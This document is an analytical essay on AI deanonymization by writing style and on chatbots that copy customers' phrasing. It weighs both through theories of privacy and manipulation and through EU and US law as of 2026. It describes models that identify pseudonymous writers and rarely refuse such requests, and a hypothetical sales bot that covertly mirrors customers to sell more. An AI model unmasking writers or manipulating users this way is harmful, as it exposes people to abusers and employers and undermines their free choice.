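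Breaking a norm counts against a practice but does not prove it wrong, because some norms are bad and some new practices are useful. Nissenbaum would next ask whose interests the practice serves, how it affects values such as free speech, and whether it serves the context's purpose. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. A burnout forum similarly depends on people speaking openly, so the vetting firm would damage it. A moderator might protect the forum by comparing two accounts to see whether one person was secretly running both.

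The theory has been popular, and *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* mentions a review that found no dissenters among the scientists who discussed it. That may be partly because the theory leaves so much open. Regular members of a forum have always recognised one another's writing, and it isn't obvious what norm, if any, covers a program that does the same. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no clear predecessor, and says that analysts can then go straight to interests, values and purposes. But people already disagreed about those. The theory is more useful for identifying what changes when posts are turned into a profile than for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

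### What is distinctive about style

Even if Priya decides not to name her employer, her writing still shows habits she doesn't choose, such as how often she uses "the". A style profile therefore consists largely of information she never meant to give anyone.

Nissenbaum discusses a similar problem with the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to infer which customers were pregnant. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy apply however the company learned of it. This answers a common defence, that a company may infer whatever it likes from purchase records it lawfully holds. By the same reasoning, permission to read Priya's posts doesn't include permission to find out her name.

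She admits that her theory is harder to apply to data that seem meaningless, such as mouse clicks, because no norms cover them. Function words pose a similar problem, since hardly anyone has expectations about who may count how often they use "of", although such counts can help identify them.

A person's writing style is also harder to change than a leaked password, because a disguised style is hard to keep up. Style does drift over the years, and AI paraphrasing can now hide some of it, but people who paraphrase everything to stay anonymous no longer sound like themselves.

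Finally, a language model may retain what it has learned about Priya's writing even after she deletes her posts.

### Publication, abusers and sock puppets

The simplest argument on the other side is that Priya published her posts, so anyone could read them, and the firm only read them more carefully.

Nissenbaum answers that it matters who gathers the information and how much they gather. A company that records ten of someone's shopping trips differs from ten people who each glimpse the trolley on one of those trips. She also cites her research with Kirsten Martin, which found that people have strong privacy expectations even about public records, such as whether someone voted. But expectations can be unreasonable, and people have less reason to complain if the site they post on warns them that posts are permanent. Publishing a text plausibly permits others to quote it, criticise it and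 even count its words for research, but it is much less clear that it permits them to name a writer who chose a pseudonym.

Some people use pseudonyms to hurt or deceive others. A sock puppet, for example, is an account that someone runs while pretending to be another person, often to fake support for their own views. Readers discussed such misuse in the comments on Schneier's blog post *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), which quotes Lermen and colleagues' study. One hoped the technique would identify teenagers who abuse other teenagers online. Another replied that a likely match couldn't prove guilt but might one day persuade a judge to issue a search warrant.

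This argument holds for some searches but not all. Even a low error rate produces many false matches when a program compares every account on a large forum with every other, but very few when a moderator compares one abusive account with five suspects. The moderator also has a complaint to investigate and may have login records to check the result against. An abuser can use the same program to look for someone who has fled, so the benefit depends on who is searching and what they must show before they are allowed to search.

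### Two accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Someone who persuades offers reasons or incentives that the other person can weigh. Someone who coerces leaves only one acceptable option, but the victim knows what is happening. A manipulator interferes with how people make up their minds, without their realising it.

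They give two examples about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of the person, who gives in. That isn't manipulation, because the temptation is obvious. In the second, other friends secretly arrange for the person to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain, and the person decides not to drink. The secrecy makes this manipulation, even though the articles may be accurate and the decision is good.

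According to Susser and colleagues, an influence is not hidden if people have a roughly correct idea of why the message is there. They need not know why it works on them, which people rarely do. For example, smokers understand that health officials put frightening pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, the smokers would be relying on a false assumption, and the influence would count as hidden.

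Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that the most worrying practices also target particular people and exploit their vulnerabilities, such as a bias, a fear or a lack of information. They aren't entirely consistent about whether manipulation has to exploit a vulnerability. *Online Manipulation* says that only hiddenness is strictly necessary, but their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) includes exploiting vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation.

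Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation needn't be hidden. A guilt trip can be blatant and still be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* likewise lists continual nagging and threats to sulk among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason. This reply preserves their definition but departs from how most people use the word.

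Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. For example, a meditation app isn't manipulating users if it sends reminders because they show users why a break would help, but it is if the company would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. Klenk accepts that this makes a great deal of ordinary selling manipulative, but he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents constantly manipulate their small children.

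### Four cases

A doctor who says "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction" isn't manipulating her patient on either account, because the patient can easily guess why she chose the simpler words, and she chose them to help the patient understand. But simple words can also mislead. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a doctor who thinks that treating a dying 90-year-old woman would waste scarce resources. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. His statement is true and easy to understand, but it would count as manipulation on both accounts because he hid his purpose, exploited a known bias, and didn't choose the wording to help her see her reasons.

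The writing assistant is harder to judge. Suppose it makes Priya's request for a May launch warmer because Sam likes warmth. Sam knows that colleagues try to be pleasant when they want something, so little is hidden from him except the use of software. But if the assistant learned from Sam's emails that he agrees to almost anything late on a Friday, and timed the request for then, it would be exploiting a vulnerability. For Klenk, the judgment depends on the purpose of the tone. The assistant is innocent if it picks wording to make Priya's reasons clear, but careless by design if it picks whatever wording gets the most agreement.

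Klenk doubted in 2021 that most AI systems could aim to reveal reasons, because they couldn't understand cause and effect. That doubt is harder to defend now that models can explain reasons at length. But such a model may still choose its words by a standard other than whether they reveal reasons.

By both accounts, it is wrong for the sales bot to copy a customer's phrasing, because the copying is hidden and targeted and gives the customer no reason to buy. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture so that religious voters will think he is like them. The voters reason sensibly, but from a false impression. A customer could similarly take shared phrasing as a sign of a shared background, which a program doesn't have.

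The accounts disagree about a bot that announces that it copies customers' phrasing to sell more. Its influence would no longer be hidden, but it would still be careless, because the copied phrasing would give customers no information about the product. Each account is partly right. The announcement helps customers by letting them discount the bot's friendliness or leave, but the copying still gives them no reason to buy.

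A message falsely presented as coming from a friend is manipulation on both accounts, even if its advice is good. It also wrongs the friend by using their identity without permission, and neither account was designed to explain that wrong. If the friend had asked an assistant to draft the message and approved it, there would be no impersonation.

### Everyone adapts to an audience

People adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to, often without noticing, and those who never do can seem rude. It is acceptable for a waitress to repeat an order in the customer's own words, so it may be acceptable for a chatbot to copy a user's wording too.

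Susser and colleagues partly answer this. They don't think autonomy means freedom from influence, which nobody has, and they count only intentional influence as manipulation. Most everyday convergence isn't meant to control anyone, and people expect it. But some of it is deliberate, as when a salesperson picks up a customer's slang, so anyone making the objection still has to explain what a machine does differently.

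Concealment can't be the whole difference, because a tactful friend doesn't announce each adjustment either, and nobody would feel betrayed to learn of it. Noticing an influence also may not protect people. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, people noticed the personal tailoring, but it still swayed them. They couldn't tell from the tailoring that the researchers had chosen the AI's recommendation in advance.

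*Generative Confidants* drew on diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from 24 people who often turned to AI for emotional support. Personalised, positive language seemed to help build their trust but also to discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the language caused either effect.

Doing something on a larger scale increases any wrong in it but doesn't make an innocent act wrong. If copying customers' phrasing won one extra sale per hundred customers, a salesperson who served 1,000 people would gain ten sales, and a program that served ten million would gain 100,000. None of the customers could tell whether they were among the 100,000. A program can also test thousands of variations and keep whatever sells, which no salesperson could do.

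Storing a profile adds a privacy problem. A salesperson soon forgets how a customer talks, but a company can keep the profile, sell it or have it stolen by someone who could use it to impersonate the customer. A bot that adapted during a conversation and then deleted what it had learned would avoid most of this problem, though it could be just as manipulative.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo thinks that influence becomes worrying when the two sides' interests diverge. Susser and colleagues object that this misses the deeper harm to autonomy, since manipulation can serve its target's interests, as in the case of the secretly planted articles. Calo's view does explain why people tolerate a friend's unspoken adjustments and resent a salesperson's. The best answer to the objection seems to combine conflict of interest with concealment, so that adapting to an audience becomes objectionable when it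 hides a purpose that would make the audience more careful if they knew it. This standard should apply to human salespeople too, because a machine's scale and memory only make the same conduct matter more.

### Influence that has no measurable effect

The sales bot may achieve nothing, since there is only weak evidence that copying a reader's style persuades anyone. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation, strictly speaking, requires success, just as deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, which they consider a cause for concern even if they don't always succeed. Their examples include the methods of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that tried to fit political advertisements to voters' personalities, though they admit that nobody knows how well those methods worked.

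But they define a manipulative practice as one that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A reasonable person who had read the experiments on style matching might not expect manipulation from the sales bot. Klenk's account avoids this problem because it depends only on what the manipulator was trying to do.

Susser and colleagues' argument is more convincing when an influence affects how someone decides but not what they choose. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. A customer who would have bought the camera anyway can still object that someone tampered with their decision.

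An attempt to influence someone can be disrespectful even if it fails, just as reading someone's diary is disrespectful even if the reader finds nothing interesting. It is a lesser wrong than an attempt that makes the person lose money or a vote. The small experiments on style matching also don't rule out an effect.

### Who bears the harm

One of Schneier's readers suggested that AI had mainly changed things for everyone who hadn't previously been worth an investigator's time, since people whom powerful enemies wanted to find had always had to be careful.

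An employer looking for a whistleblower may hold years of every employee's email and has a short list of suspects, advantages that most authorship researchers lacked. Among peer reviewers, junior researchers may be safer from a model like Claude Fable 5.2 than established ones, since it identified no conference reviewers whose names were unfamiliar to it. However, junior researchers usually have more to lose from offending a senior colleague.

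Being unknown to a model gives much less protection to someone who has left an abusive partner. The partner may have thousands of the person's messages and only needs to work out whether a particular account belongs to that person. Susser and colleagues add that some groups, such as many communities of colour in the United States, are already under closer surveillance, so more information about their members is available to anyone who wants to exploit it.

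These risks could silence people who are never identified. Someone who believes an employer can recognise their writing may not post at all, even if the belief is false, so exaggerated claims about stylometry can do some of the same damage as the technology. Nissenbaum makes a similar argument about patients who avoid doctors, but does not measure the effect. The identification experiments by Narayanan, Lermen, Desai and their colleagues measured how often programs could name writers, but not whether the risk of being named changed what people wrote. It therefore remains uncertain how much self-censorship results from style analysis.

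People whom a program wrongly names as a text's author can do little to protect themselves. They can't disguise a text they didn't write, and they may not know that anyone has compared it with their writing. An employer can reject an applicant because of a false match without saying so, which leaves the applicant no chance to point out the mistake.

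## Data protection, AI and consumer law on style profiles, 2018 to December 2026

In the European Union, a job applicant has some legal protection against a vetting firm that wrongly matches them to an anonymous post. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a firm that collects personal data about someone from other sources to tell that person, usually within a month. The person can also demand a copy of the data and make the firm correct mistakes. But the firm has these duties only if the text and the resulting profile are personal data.

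### When an unsigned text is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if the firm or someone else has a means of identifying them that it is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means does not count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

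Because the legal test for personal data takes account of technology, a text can become personal data without being changed. Identifying a blogger by style took a purpose-built program in 2012, but by 2026 anyone could cheaply use a commercial language model to try it. A firm that has stored forum posts as "anonymous" since 2012 would now struggle to defend that label, at least for people who publish a lot. The case for treating posts as personal data is weaker if no model can identify the writer.

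In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on written comments that an EU banking agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency had sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names. The court held that opinions relate to the person who expresses them, but that coded comments are personal data for the recipient only if the recipient could realistically identify the writers. By that reasoning, a conference's unsigned peer reviews could be personal data for anyone with access to a model that can identify the reviewers.

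In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, data that one organisation could link to a person would not necessarily be personal data for another organisation that couldn't. A company with a weak model could then have treated a collection of reviews as anonymous even if a company with a better model could identify the reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

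National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected the revised definition. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a Council draft of February 2026 dropped it. In October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council's agreed position keeps the existing definition, and that Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could start. On 17 November, Netzpolitik's page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition therefore remains in force in December 2026.

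### Profiling and decisions about people

Under the GDPR, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health, interests or behaviour. If a firm uses a program to rate Priya's risk of burnout from her posts, it is profiling her. Using a program only to check whether the same person wrote two texts may not be profiling, since it evaluates nothing else about the writer. It still involves processing personal data, so the firm needs a lawful basis, such as the writer's consent or a legitimate interest that the writer's own interests don't override.

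Companies cannot always rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* cite a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice found that Meta needed consent to personalise advertising on its social network with data from outside that service, partly because of the extent of its processing. A shop that built style profiles from its customers' posts on other sites would have a similar problem, though perhaps a smaller one.

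The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as rejecting a job application. The omnibus would have changed this rule too, but an early Council draft removed that change as well, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### Is a style profile biometric data?

The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, such as fingerprints. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A firm may not use such data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

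On a broad reading of the definition, a style profile can qualify as biometric data, because writing habits are behaviour, computing an authorship embedding is technical processing, and the purpose may be to single out one person. Some researchers call grammar a "behavioural biometric".

On a narrow reading, behavioural characteristics are things people do with their bodies. The European Commission takes this view in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which describe behavioural biometrics as movements, gestures and motor skills. Its examples include a person's walk, voice, signature and keystrokes. The Commission says a program that infers emotions from the way someone types uses biometric data, but one that infers them from written text doesn't.

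This is good evidence for the narrow reading. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require unique identification. If ordinary text falls outside the AI Act's definition, it is hard to see how it could fall inside the GDPR's. But the Commission was discussing emotions, not authorship, and its guidelines don't bind the courts.

In the United States, Illinois's biometric privacy law excludes writing samples. California's law covers behavioural characteristics that a business uses to establish identity, and it mentions keystroke patterns but not writing style.

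LUAR wrongly accepted many of the Enron emails that other people had written, so a match from it hardly confirms anyone's unique identification. However, the GDPR sets no minimum accuracy, and the case for meeting the definition is stronger for a system that can reliably pick out a prolific author. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail for ordinary text, but the case for the broad one will strengthen as models improve.

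A writing assistant that imitates Priya at her request would avoid the extra restrictions on either reading, because its purpose isn't to identify her. If it also recorded her typing rhythm to check that she was the one typing, it would be using biometric data. The AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, so her employer may not use software to infer anger from her typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover inferring anger from the words in her emails, although the GDPR still applies.

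### Objecting to a profile and erasing it

People can always object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. If a company relies on legitimate interest for something else, such as vetting applicants, and the person objects, it must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests.

The GDPR also lets people demand erasure of their personal data, for example after a successful objection or if the firm never had a lawful basis for using it. This right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

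How hard it is to erase a style depends on where it is stored. A company can delete a written profile, an archive of old messages, the samples it puts in a prompt, or an adapter it fine-tuned only on Priya's writing. But if her posts were among billions of texts used to train a general model, no part of the model holds only her style, because training on her posts adjusted weights that also affect how the model writes like everyone else.

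The surest remedy is to retrain the model without Priya's posts, but this can be extremely expensive and would still leave other people's quotations of her in the data. Cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, are meant to remove the influence of particular texts, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. Even if the model refuses to imitate her, it may still be able to recognise her.

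In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. One way to challenge a claim of anonymity might be to have the model imitate people from their usernames, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the Reddit experiment. A recognisable imitation, made without writing samples, would be evidence that the model had retained something about the person.

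### The AI Act and a bot that copies its customers

The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidance on the bans isn't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Companies that break a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

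Suppose a shop uses a chatbot that copies each customer's phrasing to sell more cameras. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits this only if the bot uses a banned kind of technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

**Technique.** The article covers three kinds of technique:

- Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The European Commission mostly gives examples of images and sounds too brief or faint to notice. Customers can read every word the bot writes, but they may not notice the copying, so it is unclear whether this counts.
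- Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or objectively aim to. They can include tailored messages, and techniques that a system learned without anyone intending it. The bot fits this description best if the shop kept the copying because it made customers less careful.
- Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Copying "budget fine" doesn't, but claiming to come from the customer's home town would.

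**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A minor influence isn't enough. The evidence that copying someone's style persuades them is weak, so a regulator would struggle to prove an effect from published experiments alone. The shop's own sales tests might be better evidence. The European Commission says that an intention to distort behaviour can satisfy this condition, but the article's wording also requires that the technique cause a decision. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but can consider the effect on a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

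The case against the camera bot almost certainly fails on the requirement of **significant harm**. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission also says the effect on each individual must be significant. If 100,000 customers each overspent by €20, a total of €2 million, the ban would probably still not apply. The harm would be significant if the bot sold a fraudulent investment that took someone's savings.

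Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. A bot that inferred from someone's writing that they were elderly and confused, then sold them expensive insurance they didn't need, could break this rule. The vulnerabilities covered can include debt and unemployment but not loneliness or grief, though exploiting those could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

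The Commission distinguishes all this from lawful persuasion, which is open about its purpose and helps people decide for themselves. It doesn't consider personalised advertising manipulative in itself. Simulated phishing emails used to train staff are also outside the ban, because they don't cause significant harm. A real phishing email in Dana's style could fall within the ban, because it is clearly deceptive and may cause a large loss.

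Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the act is unlikely to prevent the harm a chatbot can do by reinforcing someone's negative emotions over months. The European Commission does accept that psychological harm can accumulate, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. But it will be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm when each conversation looks harmless.

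Consumer law is a more realistic threat to the camera bot. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator has to show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, but not that it causes significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading because of how a business presents it. The regulator would still have to explain how copied phrasing misleads consumers.

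### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The shop's bot would have to disclose that it is an AI, but not that it is copying the customer's writing style.

The rule doesn't cover an email that a model drafts and Priya sends, because Sam isn't interacting with the model. The act's separate duty to label deepfakes covers only images, audio and video, so a written imitation of Dana isn't a deepfake under the act. Publishers must disclose some AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

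Telling people that a system is AI may not protect them much. Krook cites evidence that this label can deepen users' trust in the system. The Commission treats disclosure as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that a labelled chatbot can still manipulate people.

The omnibus also affects the AI Act. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on a new timetable for the duties on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used in employment, so the change matters to the vetting firm. The Act's bans on manipulation are separate from these duties.

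### The United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers larger businesses, counts inferences about someone's attitudes or behaviour as personal information if a business draws them from personal information and uses them to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see inferences it made itself. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that the business collected from the person. A shop might have to delete a customer's messages but not the conclusions it drew from them. The act also excludes much information that people have made public, so it may not cover profiles built from public posts.

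The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Copying a customer's phrasing makes no claim about the camera, so it probably isn't deceptive by itself. A California law in force since July 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote.

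Impersonation rules differ in whose identity they cover. An FTC rule that took effect in April 2024 prohibits posing as a government agency or a business, including its staff, so it could cover a fraudulent email that claims to be from "Dana in accounts". It doesn't cover someone who poses as the reader's friend. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online, credibly and without consent, to harm, threaten or defraud someone. Neither rule prohibits imitating a person's style when nobody is misled about who wrote the text.

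### The AI companies' own rules

The European Commission expects AI companies to forbid prohibited uses in their terms and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits impersonating someone to deceive, unless the user discloses the impersonation. OpenAI's October 2025 policy restricts profiling people with their private information, and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic. It mentions images and voices as examples of a likeness, but not writing style. Anthropic's 2025 policy restricts misusing private information and passing off a chatbot as a human.

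These policies don't clearly address someone who pastes in a public post and asks who wrote it, and Desai and colleagues found that the models usually don't refuse. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules, but the person whom that customer unmasked generally can't enforce the rules. The rules also have little force against someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

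### What is banned, regulated or left alone

| Practice | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing money with an email in a manager's style | Banned | Banned |
| Copying customers' phrasing to sell ordinary goods | Regulated: the shop must disclose the bot, follow the GDPR and not mislead | Regulated only if the bot deceives people |
| Matching job applicants to pseudonymous posts | Regulated by the GDPR and, in time, by the AI Act's high-risk rules | Partly regulated in California |
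| Imitating a consenting person's style | Regulated if a company stores their data | Partly regulated in California |
| Writing as accountants usually write | No specific rule, apart from disclosure by chatbots | No specific rule |
| Naming a pseudonymous writer out of private curiosity | No rule while the user keeps the name private | No general rule |

The GDPR doesn't apply to the last practice because the regulation exempts purely personal activities. That exemption ends if the user posts the name on a public website. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish woman who described her fellow church volunteers on her home page, the Court of Justice held that publishing personal data to the whole internet isn't a purely personal activity. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, unless they are committing a crime.
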